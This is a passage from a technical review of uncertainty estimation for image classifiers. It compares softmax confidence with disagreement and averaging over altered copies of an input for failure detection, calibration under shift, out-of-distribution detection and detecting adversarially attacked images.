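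A weaker score can still be useful if it catches different errors, so Kalita and Singh also tested combinations. They fitted a logistic model that predicts the probability of a correct answer from softmax confidence and the margin. Adding label stability raised its AUROC by 0.001, and adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001. Label stability correlates with the margin at 0.55 on average, but the correlation falls to 0.07 when softmax confidence is held fixed.

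A second signal would be most valuable for catching confident errors. Among predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, which is practically chance. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. Each evaluation had only about 15 such errors among some 600 predictions, so the individual estimates are rough, but they provide no evidence that label stability finds the errors that confidence misses.

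The fixed-margin test helps explain these results. For each of the 84 evaluations in the first two rows of the table, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin. Within each group that had enough errors, they measured how well the average length of the logit change separated wrong predictions from correct ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. The length of the change was also almost unrelated to the margin. The operators thus changed the logits of correct and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and the margin largely determined which predictions flipped.

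This is strong evidence that the length of the change is uninformative, but length doesn't capture direction. A change that favours the predicted class can be as long as one that favours its rival. Label stability, which partly depends on direction, did slightly better within the groups, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a model based on the margin improved the AUROC by only 0.003 on average.

The result fits earlier comparisons of more elaborate scores with softmax confidence. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical data sets and found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found softmax confidence the best method overall in a large benchmark that also covered shifted data. Disagreement also did poorly on CLIP, a model that classifies images by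 matching them to text descriptions. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) measured how much CLIP's probabilities varied across altered views of an image and found that this variance was poor at detecting CLIP's mistakes. One explanation the paper offers is that CLIP's predictions hardly change between views even when they are wrong.

Kalita and Singh's evidence is less varied than the total of 201 evaluations suggests. Of these, 159 use frozen networks, and several of those networks appear in more than one row of the table. The deficit was only 0.016 for the fully trained networks, which are closer to how engineers usually build classifiers. Those networks were also trained just once, by other people, so the three seeds vary the test images and the random noise but not the training. All the images are small, at 28 to 150 pixels wide, and all six operators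 are mild. The study therefore does not show what happens with large photographs and networks trained on them, or with operators chosen for a particular task.

### Why averaging can do better

Averaged confidence was an exception. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's prediction, recorded before they ran some of their experiments, that no score based on altered copies would beat softmax confidence on unshifted data.

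Averaging seems to improve the estimate of how likely each class is, whereas disagreement seems to add a second, noisier estimate of the same quantity. Suppose that over many harmless alterations a classifier's confidence averages 0.80 for photograph A and 0.65 for photograph B, and that any single output is typically off by 0.10. One run on each may rank them in the wrong order, giving 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B. If the errors are independent, averaging over nine altered copies of each photograph cuts the typical error to about 0.03, and the order will almost certainly be right. A disagreement score cannot separate the photographs, because the spread across copies is about 0.10 for both. In practice averaging helps less than this, because copies of one image run through one model tend to share errors, which averaging does not remove.

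Averaging also keeps the direction of each change. If confidence starts at 0.6, copies at 0.8 and 0.4 contribute equally to confidence deviation but move the average in opposite directions.

This success may mean that the redundancy condition does not hold exactly. Averaged confidence also depends only on the original logits and the changes to them, so if the condition held exactly, averaged confidence could not beat the best use of the original logits. Either softmax confidence falls well short of that best use, or the changes contain some information about correctness. The margin did no better than softmax confidence on these networks (0.921), which makes the second explanation more plausible, at least for the alterations used here.

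Those alterations were horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts, whereas the consistency score used a different set of six operators. The choice of operators may explain part of the gap between averaged confidence (0.939) and the consistency score (0.904). Averaged confidence also did not always beat softmax confidence. The two did equally well on the varied set of 13 networks, so the extra runs brought no improvement there.

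Other work also gives averaging mixed support. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and smaller sets are more useful. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) used a learned combination of the outputs on altered copies and obtained sets 10% smaller on average on data without distribution shift. But part of the benefit came from an effect that leaves the top probability unchanged, so the result is only weak evidence about averaged confidence. Averaging also assumes that the mean output over the copies stays close to the output on the original. According to *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026), this assumption fails systematically on small images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells.

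### Studies in which disagreement does better

The best early evidence for disagreement as an uncertainty signal comes from Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*. They made five altered copies of each image by flipping it, blurring it, converting it to grey, adjusting its contrast and adjusting its brightness curve. They trained a small detector network to predict, from the logits of all six versions, whether the classifier had mislabelled the original image. For comparison, they trained another detector on the original image's logits alone.

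Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, added results for a raw disagreement score that needs no training and measures how far the class probabilities move when the image is altered. The table combines failure-detection AUROCs from the two papers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Score | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
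|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Raw disagreement | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Detector, original logits only | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| Detector, logits of all versions | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Raw disagreement narrowly beats softmax confidence on all three data sets, but never beats the detector that uses only the original logits. Its advantage over softmax confidence therefore doesn't show that the copies contain anything new. That advantage also depends on the classifier and the operator. On two classifiers trained with adversarial examples, raw disagreement scored lower than softmax confidence, with 0.801 against 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 against 0.842 on CIFAR-100. In the 2018 experiments on STL-10, only the horizontal flip matched softmax confidence, while conversion to grey scored just 0.708.

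The last row is harder to reconcile with complete redundancy. Giving the detector the altered versions raised its AUROC by 0.032 on STL-10, 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.009 on ImageNet. Kalita and Singh's logistic model gained nothing, and the difference is probably due to the detector receiving more information. Their model had only two summaries of the copies, while the detector had the separate logits of every version and could average them as well as compare them. Some of its gain may therefore come from averaging. Unlike raw disagreement, the detector also needs labelled errors from the classifier.

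More recently, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, had success with a very different kind of alteration. They search for a small change to the input that brings the classifier's confidence in its predicted class close to 100%, then measure the angle between the hidden features before and after the change. A large angle suggests that the input was far from typical examples of its class. They report better risk-coverage results than standard uncertainty scores, but the search requires many runs and access to the model's gradients. Some of the baselines also look weak. For example, one baseline combines softmax confidence with a measure of the hidden features, but accuracy on the 20% of CIFAR-10 images it ranked as most reliable was 91.3%, compared with 92.1% on all images.

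Hidden features can contain information that the logits lack, since different features can produce the same logits. But much of what they contain also duplicates softmax confidence. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied scores based on the distance between an image's features and those of training images. Comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, rather than all of them, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone. When they combined the score with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The useful information that confidence lacked came from the part of the features outside their main directions of variation, and it helped most where confidence ranked errors poorly. Perturbing the input doesn't necessarily capture that information. Kalita and Singh measured how far their six operators moved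 the hidden features, and on unshifted images this score did not beat softmax confidence either.

A model that samples its answers might have changed its answer even without a perturbation, so an engineer has to rule this out as the cause of disagreement. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked four vision-language models about biomedical images in six colour schemes. As a control, they asked the same question six times about the grey version. Disagreement between colours detected errors reliably better than disagreement between repeats in only one of the 12 combinations of model and image set. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a set of medical questions, where repeating the question changed the answer for just one of 50 items. In all eight combinations that involved medical scans, the confidence the model stated in a single answer detected errors better than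 recolouring did, although none of these differences was statistically clear.

Some perturbation methods remove the evidence instead of preserving it, so a stable output becomes the warning sign. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much a vision-language model's output changed. If the output hardly changed, the model had probably not used the image. This targets a kind of stable error that ordinary disagreement misses. Even so, across 18 model-benchmark pairs, softmax confidence was the best signal in ten, a combination of signals in seven, and sensitivity to blurring alone in one.

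On a separate multiple-choice benchmark, where Zhang blurred the whole image, sensitivity detected one capable model's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 on mathematics questions and 0.87 on science questions. Those subsets had only 34 and 46 questions. For an older, weaker model, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.29, so its wrong answers tended to move more than its correct ones. Zhang suggests that the weaker model's errors came mostly from faulty reasoning, which blurring the image cannot reveal.

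## Whether averaging over altered inputs keeps probabilities calibrated under shift

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an input can improve the ranking of errors, but it also changes the stated probability, usually lowering it. Distribution shift tends to make classifiers overconfident, so the change is often in the right direction, but it may be too small or too large.

### Why averaging usually lowers confidence

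Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bear" with confidence 0.95, and gives three altered copies the same label with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The average confidence across the copies is 0.82. If predictions like this one are right 80% of the time, averaging reduces the error in the stated probability from 15 percentage points to 2, but if they are right 97% of the time, it increases the error from 2 points to 15.

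Confidence falls further when the copies disagree about the class. If the third copy had favoured "ape" with confidence 0.60, its probability for "bear" would have been 0.40 (assuming only two classes), and the average would have been 0.75. Yet the three copies' own confidences would still average 0.82. In general, for $K$ copies and classes $c$,

$$\max_c \bar p_c(x)\le\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_c p_c\bigl(T_k(x)\bigr)$$

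The top probability of the averaged prediction equals the average of the copies' top probabilities only if every copy has the same top class. Otherwise it is lower. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, make a similar argument about averages over networks. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so averaging makes predictions less confident whether or not they were already too confident.

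The inequality compares the average only with the copies, so averaging can still raise the stated confidence if the model is more confident on the copies than on the original input. In the two-class case, averaging the logits of the three "bear" copies gives a confidence of 0.86, so it lowers confidence less than averaging their probabilities does.

Averaging can also change accuracy, which affects calibration even if confidence stays the same. Rahaman and Thiery measured the combined effect with networks trained on CIFAR-100.

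| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average of unscaled networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration. After temperature scaling they were almost calibrated, and averaging made them badly underconfident. More than half of the 13.2-point calibration error comes from the 7.6-point rise in accuracy, which the predicted confidence did not reflect. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend fitting the temperature after averaging. The same reasoning applies to averages over altered copies of an input, although the effect should be smaller where the copies mostly agree.

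### When averaging lowers confidence too much

Test-time augmentation can worsen a model's calibration. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles on ImageNet. They gave each network its own random crop of the image, sometimes flipped, so augmentation required no extra runs. It improved the accuracy of deep ensembles but worsened their log-likelihood (the average log of the probability assigned to the true class). Once the temperature was refitted, the ensembles had a better log-likelihood with augmentation than without it.

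Ashukha and colleagues traced the problem to the severe crops conventional for ImageNet, and found that milder crops avoided it. But severe crops could give better final results if the temperature was refitted, probably because they make the copies more varied. With a refitted temperature, a single network averaged over random crops came close to a deep ensemble that used the same number of runs.

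These results come from unshifted data and nearly ideal conditions for calibration. Ashukha and colleagues fitted the temperature on one half of the test set and measured performance on the other, then swapped the halves. The labelled images used to fit the temperature therefore came from the test distribution. Engineers usually don't have labelled data from the new distribution after a shift.

The way a network is trained can add to the underconfidence. Mixup, a common training method, blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, which teaches the network to give less extreme probabilities. AugMix instead combines several altered versions of one image and keeps its label. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) applied both methods to deep ensembles of four networks. The table gives their ECE on ordinary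 and corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup made calibration much worse on ordinary images but better on corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues explain that networks become more overconfident as corruption increases, so some built-in underconfidence helps offset it. A method that worsens calibration on a standard test set may therefore improve it under shift.

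They attribute the underconfidence to the blended labels, not to AugMix. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, but on CIFAR-100 AugMix also raised the error on ordinary images from 2.1% to 5.1%. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports that training each network with a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data.

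Underconfidence can also persist under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy ones. The ECE was 6.6% for single networks and 15.1% for their average. Temperature scaling after averaging reduced the average's ECE to 1.7%, even though the temperature was fitted on images without the added noise. A correction fitted in advance can therefore sometimes still work on shifted data.

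*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that plain averaging can improve or worsen calibration on medical images. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a poorly calibrated skin-lesion classifier from 0.196 to 0.039, but raised that of a well-calibrated blood-cell classifier from 0.011 to 0.136. Lower confidence was probably not the only cause of the increase, because averaging over 50 altered copies also cut the blood-cell classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 79.8%.

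Both classifiers were trained on unaltered images only 28 pixels wide, so the altered copies were themselves a distribution shift. Using more copies did not solve the problem, because the errors tended to be the same across copies. Including the original image helped considerably when there were few copies and much less when there were ten or more.

### Tests on shifted images

Two studies from 2023 tested averaging on shifted data, both with convolutional networks. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, added averaging to temperature scaling and three other standard corrections. They fitted each correction on unaltered, labelled images from the training distribution. For each test image, they averaged the logits of the original and four altered copies and applied the correction to the average. The alterations were random flips, small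 rotations and zooms, brightness changes and slight warping.

The tests covered nine networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Averaging improved both ECE and the Brier score for every correction. But both measures still got worse as the corruption became stronger, with or without averaging.

For a more realistic test, Hekler and colleagues trained the networks to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The training images came from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and the shifted test images came from New York and Sydney. At both new sites, averaging improved the Brier score and the log-likelihood, although both remained worse than on familiar images. These two measures depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the improvement may not be entirely due to better calibration.

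On familiar skin images, averaging raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% but slightly raised the ECE, from 2.7% to 3.3% with temperature scaling. The ECE also rose with the other three corrections. These increases are small compared with the variation between networks, but they are expected from Rahaman and Thiery's results, since Hekler and colleagues fitted the corrections before averaging the outputs.

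The table shows how much overconfidence remained in one network's New York results. For each of two confidence levels, it gives the number of predictions above that level, out of 830 images, and how often those predictions were right.

| Method | Number above 0.80 | Accuracy | Number above 0.95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 760 | 72.6% | 666 | 74.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 540 | 75.2% | 130 | 83.8% |
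| Temperature scaling and averaging | 540 | 78.7% | 119 | 85.7% |

At a confidence cut-off of 0.80, averaging raised accuracy by 3.5 points without reducing the number of predictions, which is useful if the hospital sends every case below the cut-off to a dermatologist. Predictions with confidence above 0.95 should be right more than 95% of the time, but they were right only 85.7% of the time even with both averaging and temperature scaling. Most of the improvement at this level came from temperature scaling.

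Part of the remaining error may come from label shift. The classifier was trained on equal numbers of melanomas and moles, but only 26% of the New York images showed melanoma. Labeling every New York lesion harmless would have been right 74% of the time, about as often as the uncorrected network's most confident predictions were. Averaging cannot correct for label shift because altered copies of one image contain no information about how common melanoma is among the New York images.

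Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested a more flexible kind of averaging. Let $p(x)$ be the original probabilities and $\bar z_i$ the average logits over the copies made with the $i$-th type of alteration. The simpler of their two methods, V-ATTA, computes

$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-\omega)\,p(x)+\omega\,\operatorname{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\bar z_i\Bigr)$$

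The weights $w_i$ and an upper limit for $\omega$ come from 1,000 labelled images. For each input, the method starts with $\omega$ at this limit and lowers it until the new top class matches the original one, so accuracy stays the same. The other method, M-ATTA, has a separate weight for each class as well as each type of alteration.

The weights $w_i$ do not have to sum to 1, so they also act like a temperature. Halving them all makes the second term less confident, as a temperature of 2 would. An improvement from V-ATTA is therefore not necessarily due to the altered copies.

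Conde and colleagues fitted the methods on unshifted data and tested them under two shifts. In the first, they added noise and blur to CIFAR-10 images. In the second, they replaced the test images of AID, a collection of aerial photographs, with 1,000 photographs of the same kinds of places from another collection, UC-Merced. The table compares the ECE of V-ATTA with that of temperature scaling and of isotonic regression, which uses labelled data to replace each confidence value with the accuracy observed at similar values.

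| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, noise and blur | AID | UC-Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 31.3% | 3.1% | 30.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.2% | 22.4% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.7% | 20.0% | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| V-ATTA | 1.3% | 20.5% | 2.2% | 19.0% |

V-ATTA removed about a third of the error under each shift. The remaining error was still almost 16 times as large on noisy and blurred images as on ordinary ones, and almost nine times as large on UC-Merced as on AID. Temperature scaling, which needs only one run per image, achieved most of that reduction. Isotonic regression, which also needs only one run, did slightly better than V-ATTA on the noisy and blurred images but clearly worse on UC-Merced.

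Conde and colleagues conclude that their methods performed best overall, which is reasonable given their other measures. On a Brier score computed from the top class alone, M-ATTA did best on the noisy and blurred images, and V-ATTA did best on UC-Merced. Still, the stated probabilities were seriously misleading after either shift.

### Pretrained and vision-language models

More recent work focuses on CLIP and similar models. Much of it combines averaging with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model as it processes new inputs. (Papers often abbreviate this to TTA as well, so a result labelled "TTA" may concern either technique.)

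*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods, eight of which adapt to a single image using 64 altered versions of it. Prompt tuning, an early method of this kind, keeps the versions with the most confident predictions and adjusts the text prompt to reduce the entropy of the averaged prediction. With one version of CLIP, it raised average accuracy on four shifted variants of ImageNet from 40.7% to 43.8%. But the study found that gains in accuracy often came with lower trustworthiness, which in its benchmark includes calibration.

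According to *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026), vision-language models adapted to new domains are often poorly calibrated and overconfident.

Selecting confident copies helps explain why the effect is the opposite of plain averaging. In the earlier example, keeping only the copies at 0.95 and 0.90 gives an average of 0.925 instead of 0.82. Prompt tuning then raises confidence further by reducing the entropy of that average.

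The selected copies may not show the right object. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a crop that covers 8% of an image and shows only background. If CLIP classifies that crop confidently, the selection rule can choose it over a crop containing the object. The paper also cites earlier evidence that altering images makes CLIP overconfident. If so, even averaging over all the copies might not lower its confidence enough.

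None of these results isolates the effect of plain averaging on CLIP's calibration under shift. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* found that CLIP's outputs hardly vary across altered copies of an input, even when CLIP is wrong, which suggests that averaging would often change little.

SICL, a method from *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), bases confidence on how consistently 20 variants of an image give the same prediction, instead of averaging their outputs. It creates the variants by perturbing features in the network's hidden layers that reflect the image's style, such as its colours and textures, while trying to preserve its content. In tests on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images with a network that adapted during use, SICL had an average ECE of 2.9%, compared with 11.8% for MC dropout. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost equal, at 5.5% and 5.8%.

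SICL thus offers some evidence that disagreement can produce usable probabilities under shift. But the researchers used one of the 15 corruptions to choose the settings for every method they compared. A hospital with a new scanner might have no comparable labelled images for this.

### What survives a shift

Temperature scaling applies the same rule to every input, whereas averaging lowers confidence most where the model's predictions differ across the altered copies or are less confident. This adjustment needs no labels and can grow under shift if the model's outputs become less stable. The best evidence that averaging still helps under shift comes from Hekler and colleagues, who applied the same corrections with and without averaging and found that it helped on corrupted images and on images from new hospitals. The benefit was modest, and there is little reason to expect it on inputs where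 the model gives the same wrong answer for every copy.

Getting the overall level of confidence right is harder without suitable labels. A temperature or set of weights fitted on familiar data corrects for the overconfidence on that data, which may be much smaller than the overconfidence after a shift. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* describes the need for labelled data from the target distribution as a limitation of standard calibration methods. In Conde and colleagues' tests, corrections fitted on familiar data reduced the ECE but left it at about 20%.

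CLIP models may be an exception. According to *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), a temperature fitted on familiar data also improved CLIP's calibration on shifted test sets, including one where other models did not clearly improve. For CLIP, a single run with temperature scaling could therefore be a better starting point than averaging over dozens of altered copies of the input.

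A small labelled sample from the new setting can show whether the averaged confidence is far too high or too low. With 100 cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a 20-point gap between average confidence and accuracy, but not a gap of 2 or 3 points.

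## Which shifts disagreement detects and which it misses

On ordinary images, an operator moves the logits of correct and wrong predictions about equally, so disagreement adds little to what confidence already provides. Disagreement can add more when a distribution shift causes wrong predictions and an operator partly undoes the shift's effect. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "bear" with confidence 0.95. One is a clear photograph of a bear, and the other shows an ape that gets the label only because of noise from a faulty sensor. Confidence cannot separate them, but a slight blur removes some of the noise and hardly affects the clear photograph, so the wrong label may change while the correct one stays.

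Disagreement between a model's answers on perturbed copies of an input has no advantage over confidence if the shift also lowers the model's confidence, because a single run is then enough to detect the problem. Disagreement also doesn't help if none of the perturbations removes the cause of a mistake, because the model then gives the same wrong answer on every copy.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

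Kalita and Singh tested their 14 fully trained CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. Over all the corruptions together, the consistency score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.828, just below softmax confidence at 0.835. The gap was wider for frozen networks, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of corruptions they generated themselves. There the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, against 0.815 for softmax confidence.

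Averaging hides large differences between types of corruption. On the four types of noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. It was about 0.04 worse than the margin on blurred images, and about equal or worse on weather effects and digital distortions. The networks were also most overconfident on noise, with mean confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, label stability and confidence deviation added more to the confidence signal when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

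Blur was the most useful operator on noisy images. A consistency score based on the blurred copy alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. With the weights used here, this cuts the typical size of independent pixel noise by about 36% but mostly preserves object outlines. None of the six operators restores detail that a blur has removed, which probably helps explain the poor results on blurred images.

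Some independent evidence suggests that confidence is far too high under noise. In *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), a confidence-based estimate of the failure rate was 44 percentage points too low under the strongest Gaussian noise and 11 points too low under the strongest defocus blur. But the true failure rate was also higher under the noise, at 81% compared with 49% under the blur. Under the mildest noise, where the failure rate was 33%, the estimate was only 7 points too low. The error in the estimate may therefore depend as much on how much damage the corruption does as on its type.

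An engineer who uses disagreement alongside confidence has to decide how much weight to give each. Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicts correctness from both, and measured its improvement over a model that uses confidence alone. The improvement on noisy images depended on which labelled images they used to fit the model.

| Images used for fitting | Improvement in AUROC on noisy images |
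|---|---|
| Same type of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other types of noise | 0.067 |
| Only blur, weather and digital corruptions | 0.002 |
| Only unaltered images | 0.009 |

When they held out a different corruption family, adding disagreement worsened the result by 0.046 for blur and 0.012 for digital corruptions. They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled. That seems slightly too strong, because the plain consistency score beat the margin on noisy images without any fitting. An engineer who knows a camera has become noisy could switch to a score based on blurring without collecting labels. The fitted model fails because nothing in its training shows when to rely on disagreement.

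Strengthening the operators is not a general fix. On unshifted images, the consistency score got worse as all six became stronger, and tuning the strength on separate labelled images selected the mildest setting in 40 of 42 runs. A stronger blur might still help on very noisy images.

Added noise is unusually favourable because a simple operator removes part of it. A new scanner may change an image's contrast, resolution and framing at once, and no standard operator reverses that combination. Such shifts can be hard for any uncertainty score. According to *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, even Bayesian networks failed to select the right retinal images to refer to a doctor when the images differed from the training data.

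### Unseen classes

Kalita and Singh also measured how well each score separates familiar images from images of unseen classes. They tested the same CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN house numbers (far OOD) and CIFAR-100 photographs (near OOD). The table gives AUROCs for these two tests and for attacked versions of familiar images. The limit is the largest change allowed to a pixel on a scale of 0 to 255.

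| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Attack, limit 2 | Attack, limit 4 | Attack, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score, noise operator only | 0.910 | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of hidden features | 0.768 | 0.811 | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
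| Distance from training features | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

The consistency score detects both kinds of unseen class less well than softmax confidence does. Confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images, so it detects many of them without altered copies. The one exception is the score based on faint noise alone, which detected house numbers better than confidence in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh did not predict this result, and on CIFAR-100 the same score did slightly worse than confidence.

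The idea of perturbing an image to recognize unseen classes dates back at least to ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced. ODIN is not a disagreement score. It makes one altered copy, in which every pixel has moved slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, and uses the confidence on that copy:

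$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is the largest softmax probability at temperature $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Liang and colleagues observed that the step tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. They also used very high temperatures, such as 1,000, at which the score depends mainly on how far the top logit exceeds the average.

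With a CIFAR-10 network and a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted by mistake from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar data set, which an engineer facing an unknown shift would not have. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the method so that it did not need such images. The perturbation may also account for only part of the improvement, since *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that temperature scaling generally helped more.

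ODIN's advantage over softmax confidence has not held on every benchmark. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that for CIFAR-10 networks its AUROC was 0.822 on CIFAR-100, against 0.872 for softmax confidence, and 0.846 on house numbers, against 0.915. They explain that confidence on familiar images is often close to 1, so it has little room to rise, whereas ODIN's perturbation can make the classifier falsely confident about similar-looking images of unseen classes.

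PRO moves the pixels in the direction that lowers confidence, usually over several steps, and uses the lowest confidence it finds. This raised the AUROC of softmax confidence to 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.924 on house numbers, but reduced it from 0.926 to 0.910 on handwritten digits. The benefit mostly disappeared for networks trained on ImageNet. With more classes to distinguish, the perturbation also lowered confidence more on familiar images, which made them harder to separate from unfamiliar ones.

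Ordinary corruptions can have a similar effect without a search. *What If the Input is Expanded in OOD Detection?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that corrupting images reduced a network's confidence more on unfamiliar images it was overconfident about than on familiar ones it was unsure of. Using a corrupted copy alone made detection worse, because confidence on familiar images fell too, but averaging the confidence on the original and corrupted copies improved detection. Adding this averaging to an existing OOD detector for ImageNet cut the share of unfamiliar plant photographs accepted as familiar from 29% to 14%, again with a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images.

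Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to fine detail. A network may be confident about an unfamiliar image because its small textures resemble those of a known class, and a corruption disrupts those textures. Familiar objects also have a recognizable overall shape, which survives the corruption. This could explain why faint noise worked on house numbers, although Kalita and Singh did not test it.

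### Attacked inputs

Adversarial attacks meet both conditions for disagreement to help. They make the classifier confident in a wrong class, but often depend on a precise pattern of pixel changes that blurring or compression can disrupt. Kalita and Singh tested projected gradient descent, the standard attack. At the smallest limit on pixel changes, the consistency score separated attacked from ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax confidence. It also ranked errors far better than softmax confidence on a mix of ordinary and attacked images, at 0.87 against 0.32.

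An AUROC below 0.5 means that softmax confidence was usually higher on attacked images than on ordinary ones. At the largest limit the AUROC was 0.023, so flagging the most confident predictions would have given an AUROC of 0.977 and beaten the consistency score. But this rule would be nearly useless for detecting unseen classes, which lower confidence, and on ordinary data it would flag the most reliable predictions first. The consistency score has the advantage that a low value is a warning sign of both attacks and unseen classes.

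The consistency score did worse as the attacks became larger, probably because the same mild operators removed less of their effect. Faint noise was the worst operator against attacks and was almost useless. It typically changes a pixel by about 2.5 levels out of 255, and unlike a blur it does not smooth away the attack's pattern. The best single operator differs between shifts. Blur was most useful on noisy images, and noise was useful on house numbers.

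Attacked images were easier still to detect from the network's hidden features. The six operators moved these features much further for attacked images than for ordinary ones, which gave AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94. This measure requires access to a hidden layer, and it did worse than softmax confidence on both kinds of unseen class.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) provides independent evidence from four larger networks trained on ImageNet. Its detector compares the class probabilities for an image with those for a mirrored and a slightly cropped copy. It combines this comparison with a measure based on the logits and a measure of how close the hidden features are to changing the prediction. On all four networks, the detector had a higher average AUROC across ten types of attack than any of 15 other detectors. This supports using consistency as one component of a detector, but does not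 show how much the altered copies contributed.

Comparing whole probability distributions detects smaller changes that label disagreement misses. If the probability of "bear" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on a perturbed copy, the label stays the same, but the distributions clearly differ. This fits the results of Kalita and Singh, whose consistency score detected attacks better than label stability alone at every limit.

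The attackers in these tests ignored the detector, and an attacker who knows how it works can defeat it.

### Label shift and stable errors

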